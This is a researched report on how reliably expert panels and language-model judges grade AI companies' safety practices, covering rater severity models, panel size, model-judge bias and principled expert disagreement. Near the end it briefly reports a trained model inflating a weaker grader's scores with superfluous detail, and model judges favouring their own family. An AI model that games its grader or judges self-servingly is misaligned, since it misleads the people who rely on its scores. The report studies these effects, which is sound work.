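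The grades don't show whether Expert 3 is too strict or the other two are too lenient. Statisticians often adjust scores to the standard of an average rater, which here would give K a 2.67, L a 2.37 and M a 1.67. K still comes first, but with a C+ instead of a B. The correction settles the ranking but not the letter grades, which depend on whose standard the publisher uses.

### The many-facet Rasch model

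Real experts don't differ by exactly one letter every time. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989, handles this by working with probabilities. A facet is anything that affects the score, such as the rater or the criterion. For company grades, the model is:

ln(probability of a grade / probability of the next lower grade) = company quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − step difficulty

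The left-hand side is the log-odds of the higher grade, measured in logits. The step term allows for some grades being harder to reach than others. For instance, going from a B to an A may be harder than going from a D to a C.

Suppose a company's quality is 1.5 logits, the criterion's difficulty is 0.5 and the step from C to B is 0. For a rater of average severity (0), the log-odds are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 − 0 = 1.0, so a B is e^1.0 = 2.7 times as likely as a C. For a strict rater with a severity of 1.5, the log-odds are −0.5, so a B is 0.6 times as likely as a C. A computer program works backwards from the grades to find the qualities, difficulties and severities that fit them best.

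According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the model treats each rater as an independent expert rather than a "scoring machine". Raters can be as strict as they like if they are consistent. This suits experienced raters, since training tends to make them more consistent without making them equally strict.

In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes applied the model to a test of German as a foreign language. Eighteen trained raters scored essays by 307 people on a four-level scale numbered 2 to 5, with two raters per essay. For a typical essay, the model predicted an average score of 3.00 from the strictest rater and 4.23 from the most lenient, a difference of more than one level.

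Correcting for severity changed the final level of 53 people, or 17%. One of them happened to be rated by the two strictest raters. The raters' scores averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4, but the corrected average was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. These two raters agreed better than most pairs did, with a weighted kappa of 0.67, so anyone who checked only their agreement would have thought their scores especially trustworthy.

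Eckes had no independent measure of how well people wrote, so the study shows that the correction matters but not that every corrected level was right. The correction also assumes that a rater is equally strict with everyone. A rater who is harsh only on certain essays, or an expert who is harsh only on xAI, breaks this assumption.

Correcting for severity hardly affects the ranking if every expert in a domain grades all nine companies. It matters more when an expert leaves a company out, perhaps because of a conflict of interest. Suppose one of three experts grades a letter lower than the other two and doesn't grade Mistral. That expert's strictness lowers the other eight companies' average grades by a third of a letter but doesn't affect Mistral's.

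### Why raters have to overlap

In the example of three experts, suppose Expert 2 had not graded K and Expert 1 had not graded M. Only Expert 3 would then have graded those two companies, and nobody could tell whether their low grades came from a strict expert or from poor safety practices. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* warns that the software's results can be ambiguous or misleading when groups of raters share no cases. Comparisons within a group are still valid, so K would still rank ahead of M.

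A small overlap in what raters score can be enough to make raters comparable across a panel. In the German test, one rater scored two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. Without those extra scores, the raters would have split into three groups, with no way to compare raters in different groups.

Comparisons between the AI Safety Index's domains also need links. If nobody graded both governance and risk assessment, readers couldn't fairly compare Google DeepMind's C− for governance with its C+ for risk assessment. An expert who grades both domains links them, but only if equally strict in both. Experts may well be stricter about the subject they know best, so two or three linking experts would be safer than one.

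### Anchoring vignettes

Publishers can also create an overlap by asking every rater to score the same invented cases. Gary King and colleagues proposed these cases, called anchoring vignettes, in 2004 as a way to compare survey answers from different countries. The vignettes in this example are about outside testing:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette 1: no outside testers, but the company publishes its own results | D | F |
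| Vignette 2: one named tester with a week of access | C | D |
| Vignette 3: three named testers, one of which publishes its own report | B | C |
| A real company | C | C |

Both experts give the real company a C, but Expert A considers it about as good as vignette 2 and Expert B about as good as vignette 3. Expert B therefore has the higher opinion of the company and would have given it a B on Expert A's scale.

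This reasoning holds only if both experts understand the vignettes in the same way and grade invented companies by the standards they use for real ones. The second condition is doubtful when the real companies are famous. An expert may judge an invented company only on its description but let Anthropic's reputation influence Anthropic's grade, and vignettes would not reveal this halo effect.

### What V-Dem has learned

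The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, uses vignettes on a much larger scale. More than 4,200 experts have scored countries on questions such as how free people are from political killings. About five experts independently score each country. On the political killings question, 2 means the authorities "somewhat" respect this freedom and 3 means they "mostly" do. Experts can easily understand these words differently.

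*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project corrects for this. The model assumes that each expert perceives a country's true level with some random error, then compares that perception with personal boundaries between the scores. It estimates the true levels, each expert's boundaries and the size of each expert's errors. Unlike the Rasch model described above, which shifts all of a rater's boundaries by the same amount, V-Dem's model can move them separately, which allows for an expert who is strict about awarding a 4 but lenient about awarding a 1. It also gives more weight to experts who seem to make smaller errors.

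Most of V-Dem's experts know only one country well. To link their ratings, the project asks some to score a second country over a long period and others to score several countries for a single year. Since 2016 it has also used vignettes that don't name a country or a year. The researchers try to write each vignette to fall near the boundary between two scores, where an expert's answer is most informative.

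Writing good vignettes has proved difficult. If experts can't agree on which of two vignettes describes the freer country, their answers are of little use for estimating where each expert draws the line between ratings. In 2018, V-Dem replaced about 20% of its worst-performing vignettes.

V-Dem still has too little overlap to make scores fully comparable between countries. For example, all of the experts rating the Netherlands agreed that it was free from political killings in 2013 and 2014, but a version of the model with weak starting assumptions gave those years a lower score than the years before. Because little connected these experts to the rest, the model had pulled the country's scores towards the middle of the scale. V-Dem now starts from the experts' average scores and moves away from them where the data show that experts use the scale differently. Where the overlap is thin, its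 estimates stay close to the plain averages, so the model does little to improve on them.

Marquardt and Pemstein argue in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* (2018) that a plain average can be inaccurate because experts differ in knowledge and in how they read the scale. They also compared several methods on simulated data in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* (2021). Pemstein and colleagues report that V-Dem's model usually did as well as the alternatives or better. But Marquardt and Pemstein helped develop the model, and a simulation can include only the kinds of error its designers think of.

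A panel grading AI companies needs vignettes less within a single edition, because seven experts can all read about the same nine companies. Vignettes would help more when the panel changes, because a new expert could grade the same vignettes as the expert who left.

### How many raters are enough?

Personal differences between experts matter less as a panel grows. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much:

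reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In this formula, r is the reliability of a single rater and n is the number of raters. In the 1996 analysis of supervisors' ratings, r was 0.52. With seven such raters, the formula gives a reliability of 7 × 0.52 / (1 + 6 × 0.52) = 3.64 / 4.12, or 0.88. If grading AI companies is harder and r is 0.27, the reliability with seven raters is 1.89 / 2.62, or 0.72.

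| Raters | Reliability if one rater has 0.52 | Reliability if one rater has 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The first few raters improve reliability the most. To reach a reliability of 0.90, a publisher would need nine raters in the better case and 25 in the worse one. A panel of seven looks reasonable if single experts are about as reliable as supervisors, but grades are much less reliable in a domain that only three of the seven grade.

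The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If all seven experts admire a company for the same mistaken reason, the formula treats their shared mistake as a real difference between companies. For the same reason, a publisher shouldn't apply it to scores that experts have changed after a discussion. Like the correlation of 0.52, its results apply to rankings more than to letter grades.

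### Generalisability theory

The Spearman-Brown formula treats all disagreement as one kind of error. A publisher can use generalisability theory, which Murphy and DeShon recommended for job ratings, to predict how adding raters, criteria or both would change reliability. The variances in this example are invented.

| Source | What it means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Some companies are better overall | 0.50 |
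| Rater | Some experts are stricter | 0.10 |
| Criterion | Some criteria are harder to meet | 0.10 |
| Company × rater | An expert rates a particular company unusually high or low | 0.15 |
| Company × criterion | A company does unusually well or badly on a particular criterion | 0.10 |
| Rater × criterion | An expert is stricter on a particular criterion | 0.05 |
| Remainder | Everything else, including careless mistakes | 0.30 |

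Averaging reduces each source of error by the number of raters, criteria or combinations that it involves. For a ranking, the error is:

(company × rater) / raters + (company × criterion) / criteria + remainder / (raters × criteria)

With six raters and four criteria, the error variance is 0.15 / 6 + 0.10 / 4 + 0.30 / 24 = 0.0625. The reliability of the ranking is the company variance divided by the sum of the company variance and this error variance, or 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.0625) = 0.89. Letter grades also depend on how strict the raters are and how hard the criteria are, so the remaining three sources of variance count as error too, and the reliability falls to 0.82.

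A publisher that can afford 24 scores per company could divide the work in several ways:

| Raters | Criteria | Reliability of the ranking | Reliability of the letter grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

A single rater does badly even with 24 criteria, because extra criteria don't cancel out that person's general opinion of a company. Twelve raters with two criteria do slightly worse than six with four, because two criteria give a less complete picture of each company. The calculation treats the criteria as a sample from a longer list the publisher could have used. A publisher interested only in its own criteria would not count a company's uneven performance across them as error.

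The Future of Life Institute could do this analysis with its six domains instead of criteria, since its experts don't grade individual indicators. The result would show whether to recruit more experts or ask the current ones to cover more domains.

### How easily could a letter grade change?

In the summer 2026 index, Anthropic's overall score was 2.66, a C+, and a B− starts at 2.70. Suppose all seven experts graded every domain and one of them had given Anthropic a grade one step higher in each, such as a B instead of a B−. A step is usually 0.3 points, so the average would rise by 0.3 / 7, or about 0.04, which could be enough for a B−. If fewer experts graded each domain, one expert's grades would matter more.

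The letters also depend on how the Future of Life Institute converts scores. It treats the value of each letter as a minimum, so a 2.66 is a C+ even though it is much closer to a B− (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). Rounding to the nearest letter would give different results:

| Company | Score | Published letter | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
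| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

With rounding, six of the nine companies would get a better letter, and only one would fail instead of three. Using minimums is legitimate, but one of the institute's main findings, that a company from each of the United States, China and Europe failed, depends on that choice.

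Even with a reliability of 0.88, each score is quite uncertain. The typical error is the standard deviation of the companies' scores multiplied by the square root of one minus the reliability. The nine overall scores have a standard deviation of 0.85, so the typical error would be 0.85 × √0.12 = 0.29, or about one step on the letter scale. With a reliability of 0.72, it would be 0.45. The reliability of the overall scores is unknown. It could be higher, because each overall score averages six domains.

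### Why a gap can be firmer than a grade

Suppose three experts give company P an A−, a B− and a C−, and give company Q a B+, a C+ and a D+. The strictest and most lenient experts differ by two grade points on each company, so either company's average would change a lot with different experts. But every expert puts P 0.4 points ahead of Q, so any panel drawn from these three would too. Severity cancels out of the gap because each expert is equally strict with both companies.

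Other disagreements don't cancel. If an expert overrates P and underrates Q, both mistakes affect the gap between the two companies. A gap is more reliable than a single grade only if experts differ more in their general severity than in their opinions of particular companies. The table shows two hypothetical panels of seven, with all figures in grade points.

| | Mostly differences in severity | Mostly differences about companies |
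|---|---|---|
| Spread in severity | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Spread in other disagreements | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Typical error of one company's average | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Typical error of a gap, same experts | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Typical error of a gap, separate panels | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was 0.38 points. That is more than twice the typical error on the first panel, so Anthropic would probably still lead with different experts. On the second panel, the lead is only slightly larger than the typical error. The published averages don't show which panel is more like the institute's. The institute could report how many of its experts placed Anthropic above OpenAI without revealing anyone's grades.

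Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud was only 0.01 points. If seven experts each graded all six domains, changing one of the 42 grades by a 0.3-point step would change a company's score by 0.3 / 42 = 0.007. Two such changes could reverse the order, so the two companies are best treated as tied.

### What nine companies are too few to estimate

The formulas for panel size depend on the reliability of a single expert, which can't be estimated precisely from grades of only nine companies. If seven experts graded all nine and their grades gave a single-rater reliability of 0.52, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.82. The reliability of the seven-expert average could then be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.97. Adding criteria would not solve this, because the publisher would still be comparing the same nine companies.

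Severity is somewhat easier to estimate. In the German test, the severity estimate for a rater who gave 57 scores had a standard error of 0.26 logits, and the strictest and most lenient raters were 4.64 logits apart. An expert who covers every domain of the Safety Index gives 54 grades. If those grades were as informative as the German scores, a statistician could distinguish two experts whose severities were more than about 0.7 logits apart. The estimates would be much less certain for experts who grade only one or two domains, and for experts with a strong halo, whose six grades for a company partly repeat the same judgement.

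The index has too few grades to support more detailed models. Its scale runs from A+ to F, so for each expert, V-Dem's method would have to estimate 12 boundaries between letter grades from 54 ratings or fewer. An expert who never gives an A provides almost no information about where their A begins. Each expert also gives a company at most six grades, too few to show reliably whether that expert is unusually harsh towards it.

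A company that gets an F from every expert in every domain is also difficult to score, because the grades show that it is below the scale's lowest boundary but not how far below. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* explains that a person who answers every question on a test correctly has an infinite ability in the Rasch model, so software has to report an arbitrary large number instead. The same happens in the other direction to a company with all Fs.

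The institute could avoid these problems with a simpler check. It could recalculate each company's score seven times, leaving out a different expert each time, and publish the range of letter grades. If all seven experts had equal weight in Anthropic's 2.66, leaving out any expert whose grades for the company averaged 2.42 or less would raise the score to a B−. Anthropic's entry would then read "C+ to B−", showing readers that the letter grade depended on a single expert.

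## Can language models serve as additional raters?

Language models can help human raters by finding relevant passages and flagging odd scores, but the evidence so far doesn't support letting them set a company's grade. Their scores often differ a lot from experts' scores, and they are bad at detecting what a document leaves out.

A publisher would want to use language models because they could score much faster than people. SaferAI's small team had to produce 780 scores for 12 companies. A model could score every document against every criterion in an afternoon and do it again the next day. It could also rescore the evidence from old editions, so that every year's grades followed one standard.

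At least one rating already relies on language models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes a program that searches the web for what developers have published about their models. Three language models then label the coverage of each topic, such as child safety or deception, as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label counts. Scoring 50 AI models cost less than $3 in total.

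xAI was among the highest scorers, at about 80%, although the AI Safety Index gave the company an F in summer 2026. Both results could be right, because the Atlas measures how much a company has written and not how safe its practices are. But Mamirov and colleagues validated their program by running it on many kinds of AI model. This shows that it can handle varied documents, not that human raters would choose the same labels.

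### How close are models' scores to experts' scores?

The test most like grading a safety framework comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five models compare the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with other policy documents. For each of 15 topics, such as security or data quality, a model rated the overlap between two documents from 0 to 5. Three AI safety researchers did the same for two of the pairs, both involving White House documents. The models' scores differed from the researchers' by one to two points on average.

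The researchers didn't fully agree with each other either. Their published scores differ by an average of 0.6 points for one pair of documents and 1.0 for the other, and they had read model-written summaries before scoring, which may have made their scores more alike. The models were further from the researchers than the researchers were from each other, but the gap is smaller than it first appears. Adding a detailed rubric and examples to the models' instructions, which had neither, might reduce it. Semitsu and colleagues recommend using models to draft comparisons that a person then reviews.

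In a study of dangerous AI capabilities, a language model judge ranked results roughly as experts did but gave higher scores. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three experts score how well AI models resisted attempts at misuse and how harmful their answers were. The experts agreed closely, with ICCs of 0.91 and 0.85. The judge's rankings correlated with theirs at 0.78 and 0.63, but its scores were 23.8 and 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. That difference would be about one letter grade if five grades divided the scale evenly. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only for ranking.

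Models can also be too strict. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic grade research plans against detailed rubrics, and compared the results with the majority view of three human experts. When the experts thought a plan failed a rubric item, each model agreed at least 89% of the time, but when they thought it passed, the models agreed only 22% to 49% of the time. Kappa between a model and the experts was between 0.10 and 0.25, and using the three models' majority vote didn't improve it. The experts' leniency may explain part of the disagreement, since they tended to pass any item that a plan addressed, even imperfectly.

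Some language models score too generously and others too strictly, so a publisher can't correct a model's scores by subtracting a standard amount. It would have to measure how generous or strict its chosen model is when applying the publisher's criteria.

The three models agreed more with each other than with the experts. They gave the same verdict on 72% to 83% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.37 to 0.42. Agreement was highest on whether a plan covered everything an item asked for (about 0.57 to 0.63) and much lower on whether it had overlooked flaws or justified its approach (about 0.35 or less). Like human raters, the models agreed more on what a document contains than on how good it is.

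### Noticing what is missing

For many safety frameworks, a rater's most important finding is that something is missing. The median company in SaferAI's ratings scored only 18%, according to Stelling and colleagues, so raters spend much of their time confirming that a document doesn't contain something.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this skill on notes of medical consultations. They copied accurate notes and removed, added or altered one fact in each copy. A model judge then read the consultation transcript and scored the notes. They measured how often the judge scored a flawed copy below the accurate version, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 50%.

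Eight versions of the judge scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% on missing ones. Fox and colleagues think omissions are harder for the judge because they leave no text to check against the transcript. Human reviewers may not have the same weakness. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, though only a quarter to a third of either.

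A language model that grades a whole safety framework at once could make the same mistake. It might give credit for a clear chapter on testing without noticing that the company never says when it would stop developing a dangerous model.

Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One such method caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of the accurate ones. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Narrow rating criteria already provide a list of things to look for, so SaferAI's 65 criteria should suit a model better than the AI Safety Index's single grade for a whole domain.

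Even these methods missed most omissions, and they failed when the note still mentioned the omitted fact elsewhere. For example, a note's conclusion might refer to an examination finding that the note no longer records. Similarly, a safety framework could mention "our thresholds for pausing development" in its introduction but never set any, and a model might award the point because it found the phrase.

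Most of the judges in this study had no room to reason before answering. One judge improved from 55% to 67% on omissions when given more room, so newer models that reason for longer may do better.

### How much depends on the choice of judge?

A publisher that uses a model as a rater must choose the model, its instructions and its rating scale. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, show how much these choices can matter. They took five tests of whether AI models give harmful answers, each with its own prompts and its own scorer (a judge model with instructions and a scale). They gave all the prompts to 13 AI models and had every scorer judge every answer.

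For one set of prompts, one scorer classified 97% of the answers as unsafe, while another classified about 12% of the same answers that way. Across the study, changing the scorer typically moved an AI model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points against 9.9). Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because it covers only 13 models.

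Rankings were stable at the top and bottom but not in the middle. The safest model always ranked in the top three, while one model adapted for finance moved nine places depending on the prompts and scorer. Company ratings could easily have the same problem, since many companies have similar scores.

Scorers with strict thresholds and explicit rules gave more consistent results. Fox and colleagues also found that models agreed more when they had written rules. Two models judging how serious each medical detail was had a kappa of 0.18 without a rubric, while a different pair with a rubric reached 0.66.

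A publisher that rescores old editions would therefore need to keep the model and its instructions fixed. This may be impossible with a model that only its developer can run, because the developer can update or withdraw it. The publisher could save a copy of an open-weight model, but would still have to rescore the old evidence whenever it switched to a better model.

### Repeated runs are not a panel

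The judges in the medical study gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time. A publisher could report that figure as excellent agreement, even though the judges were close to guessing about omissions. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, as does a supervisor who rates the same worker twice.

The Spearman-Brown formula overstates the reliability of averaging repeated runs of one model, because it assumes that raters make independent errors, while the runs share the same training and blind spots. If eight runs correlate at 0.9, the formula gives their average a reliability of 8 × 0.9 / (1 + 7 × 0.9) = 0.99. When Fox and colleagues asked a judge eight times instead of once, its success with omissions rose by no more than about five percentage points. Repeated runs are still useful for finding criteria on which a model's ratings vary, since the publisher may need to reword those.

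Adding a second judge from the same model family, meaning the same developer's series, may not help much either. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested this on prompts with misleading cues, such as an appeal to authority, and found that the second judge corrected only a fraction of the first one's errors. Models from different developers are more promising, but even they can share a standard that differs from the experts'. The three models that graded research plans came from three companies, and their majority vote was still far from the experts' view.

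### Who made the judge?

Most strong language models come from companies that these ratings cover. In the Japanese study, four of the five models that compared policy documents came from companies that the AI Safety Index grades (Mistral, Alibaba, Google and OpenAI). If an index excludes human experts with conflicts of interest, it would be hard to justify using these models as raters without checking them for bias.

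Some model judges favour their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families choose between pairs of answers written by other models. A judge may often choose its own family because that family writes better answers, so the researchers compared how much support each family's answers got from its own judge and from the other three. Answers from Google's Gemma family, for instance, got 54% support from the Gemma judge and 46% from the others. All four judges favoured their own family by this measure, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

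The advantage remained after the researchers accounted for human opinions of the answers. Familiarity may partly explain it, because judges could more easily predict text from their own model family. Adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

In another study, the models ranked in the same order whichever company made the judge. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, had models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI answer 615 business-school questions, and a smaller model from each company grade the answers. The top two models were only 1.2 points apart in the main results, so anything more than a slight bias would probably have changed the order. These judges checked each answer against a list of specific criteria, whereas the judges in the first study chose the better answer. Specific criteria may therefore leave less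 room for favouritism.

However, the judges of the business answers ranked the three models identically on only 35% of individual questions. Their errors largely cancelled out over 615 questions, but SaferAI rates each company on only 65 criteria, so more of the error would remain.

Neither study tested whether a model gives its own maker's safety framework higher scores than it deserves. If a company drafts its documents with its own model, the familiar style could raise the score that model gives. A model may also have learned a flattering account of its maker during training. A publisher could check for this bias by having models from several companies score every framework. Suppose Claude gave Anthropic an average of 45% and models from other companies gave it 38%. The publisher would also need to check whether Claude gave every company higher scores. If Claude scored the other companies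 two points higher than the other models did, about five of the seven points would look like favouritism.

A company could also tailor its documents to the model that grades them. Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans that a weaker model would score highly. After about 120 training steps, the weaker grader's scores kept rising, but a stronger grader's scores stopped keeping pace. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. A company that knew which model would grade its framework could likewise revise the text until the score rose, without making any new commitments.

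### What could a publisher use models for now?

Finding evidence is the safest use of a language model, because a person can check any passage the model quotes. The AI agent in the 2025 Transparency Index found evidence that the researchers had missed. Models can miss passages too, so the publisher should use a model's search to supplement the human search, not replace it.

Models could also flag inconsistent human scores. Suppose a model usually scores companies one level lower than SaferAI's researchers do on whether a senior executive is responsible for risk, but scores Cohere two levels higher than they do. The model may be wrong, but someone should reread Cohere's framework. The researchers should finish their own scores before they see the model's.

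Before a model sets grades, its publisher should test it on real company documents:

| Possible problem | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| It uses a different standard from experts | Experts and the model score the same criteria separately | The model is no further from the experts than they are from each other |
| It overlooks omissions | Delete a key passage from a framework and score both versions | The score falls on the criteria that the passage supported |
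| It favours its maker | Models from several companies score every framework | No company gains from having its own model as the judge |
| It depends on small choices | Change the model version or reword the instructions | The letter grades stay the same |
| Companies can write for it | Rewrite a framework at greater length with no new commitments | The score doesn't rise |

The deletion test would be the easiest to start with. A publisher could remove the passages that SaferAI cites, one at a time, and check whether the model's rating changes.

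## What if experts disagree for good reasons?

Training, discussion and statistical correction help when raters miss evidence or use a scale differently. They help much less when two experts have read all the evidence, understand the scale and still disagree about what a company ought to do. Publishers should show this kind of disagreement, because an average hides it.

Experts on AI safety can disagree about which risks matter, how much precaution is enough and what to conclude from missing evidence. In the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, for example, one reviewer criticised companies for testing too narrow a set of dangers and called their focus "out of touch with the reality of risks". Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". An expert with this view could give a low grade to the company with the best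 interpretability research.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues studied this kind of disagreement. They had four AI models answer invented messages from people with problems such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders. Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written them.

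The psychiatrists had most of the usual help. Every point on every scale had a description, and they attended a 90-minute session where they discussed the descriptions, scored practice answers and compared their results. They still agreed poorly:

| Quality | ICC for one rater | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
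| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All scores pooled | 0.269 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

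Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the pooled ICC from 0.269 to only 0.525. They also disagreed more about the most dangerous subjects. Their scores differed from their shared average by about 0.60 points for answers that might encourage suicide or reinforce hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention deficit disorder.

In interviews after the scoring, the psychiatrists described different outlooks. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and mostly passed those that couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Because an AI model can't access this information, C wanted its answers to include an explicit disclaimer that it was not a professional.

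These outlooks led to the most disagreement over boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer explains the model's limits and recommends professional help. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 answers that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which neither expert chose for those answers and which the scale describes as a partial disclaimer with slightly too directive advice.

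Rater C gave the lowest scores of the three raters for boundaries and empathy but the highest on both harm scales. Jafari and colleagues interpret the high harm scores as a sign that C saw more danger, but on their published scales a 5 means no foreseeable harm. C was therefore not uniformly strict, and a statistical correction for overall strictness would raise harm scores that were already the most favourable of the three.

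### Principled disagreement or careless scoring?

A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. Random mistakes should go in both directions about equally, so they can't be the main explanation. But a careless rater who gave nearly every answer a 2 without reading it would also produce a lopsided pattern.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled. The interviews support this, but they took place after the scoring, and the psychiatrists may have found reasons for scores they had already given. Each psychiatrist also scored each answer only once, so nobody knows whether they would give the same scores again. The study had only one expert per outlook, so it can't separate the effect of an outlook from that expert's own habits.

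The statistics are also weaker evidence of conflict between raters than they seem. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the researchers interpret as a sign that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. But alpha can also be negative when raters differ only in strictness. If one rater gives four answers 4, 4, 5 and 5 and another gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3, they put the answers in the same order, yet alpha is −0.40.

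Some of the disagreement about boundaries may come from the wording of the scale. Level 2 combines having no disclaimer with straying into diagnosis or treatment plans, and level 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role. An answer with no disclaimer and only cautious advice fits neither level. C may have chosen 2 because of the missing disclaimer, and A may have chosen 4 because of the cautious advice. If the scale had asked about disclaimers and diagnosis separately, they might have agreed on both questions and had only a principled disagreement about how much a disclaimer matters.

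A publisher could use several checks to tell the two apart:

| Check | Careless scoring | Principled disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The expert scores the same case again weeks later | The score often changes | The score usually stays the same |
| The expert writes down a standard before scoring | The standard predicts the scores poorly | The standard predicts the scores well |
| Someone points out a missed fact | The gap between experts closes | The gap remains |
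| Experts score cases that their standards treat alike | They still disagree | They mostly agree |

Jafari and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could try a version of the second check on the psychiatrists. If C followed the standard described in the interview, the few answers that C scored above 2 should contain a reminder that the user is talking to an AI, and the others should not.

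### When no news may be good news

The Safety Index's reviewers disagreed about whether DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral should receive any credit for the lack of reported retaliation when none of the three has published a whistleblowing policy.

Both positions are reasonable, and part of the difference may be factual. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has punished a whistleblower. If outsiders would hear about 60% of such cases, the absence of reports lowers that chance to 15% (0.12 / 0.82). If they would hear about only 10%, it lowers the chance to 28% (0.27 / 0.97). An expert who thinks news of retaliation usually gets out should therefore give companies more credit for the absence of reports than one who thinks it rarely does.

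Evidence could narrow this gap. For instance, the Future of Life Institute mentions a documented case of retaliation at Alibaba Cloud, so news of retaliation sometimes gets out of Chinese companies. But two experts could agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about whether a company has to prove that it protects its employees, and more evidence wouldn't settle that disagreement.

### What does a C mean if every expert weighs the evidence differently?

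The Future of Life Institute lets its experts weight the indicators so that they can emphasise what they consider most critical. This helps in the domain on current harms, where only one of the nine indicators covers safety incidents. With equal weights, incidents would make up 11% of the grade, however serious they were. An expert who sets the weights can instead decide that a model that produces sexualised images of children deserves an F, whatever its benchmark results.

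The disadvantage is that readers can't tell what a grade means. OpenAI was among the strongest companies on safety benchmarks but got a C for current harms, and reviewers mentioned a lawsuit over a user's suicide. The C could mean that the experts considered the lawsuit very serious, or that they placed little value on benchmarks. With fixed weights, readers could look up how much each part counted.

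Experts may also weigh the same evidence differently for different companies. The index covers military use of AI at all nine companies, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on it. Yet the institute reports that the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. Readers can't tell whether the reviewers had a good reason for this, such as a reported link between Anthropic's model and a strike on a school, or whether they considered the other companies' military work without mentioning it.

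### Evidence that only some people have seen

Experts can also disagree because one of them has seen more evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks of its own models, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low. But examples missing from the public version led them to judge Anthropic's monitoring of its models weaker than the public evidence suggested.

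A second part of the report concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", but in the private version called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

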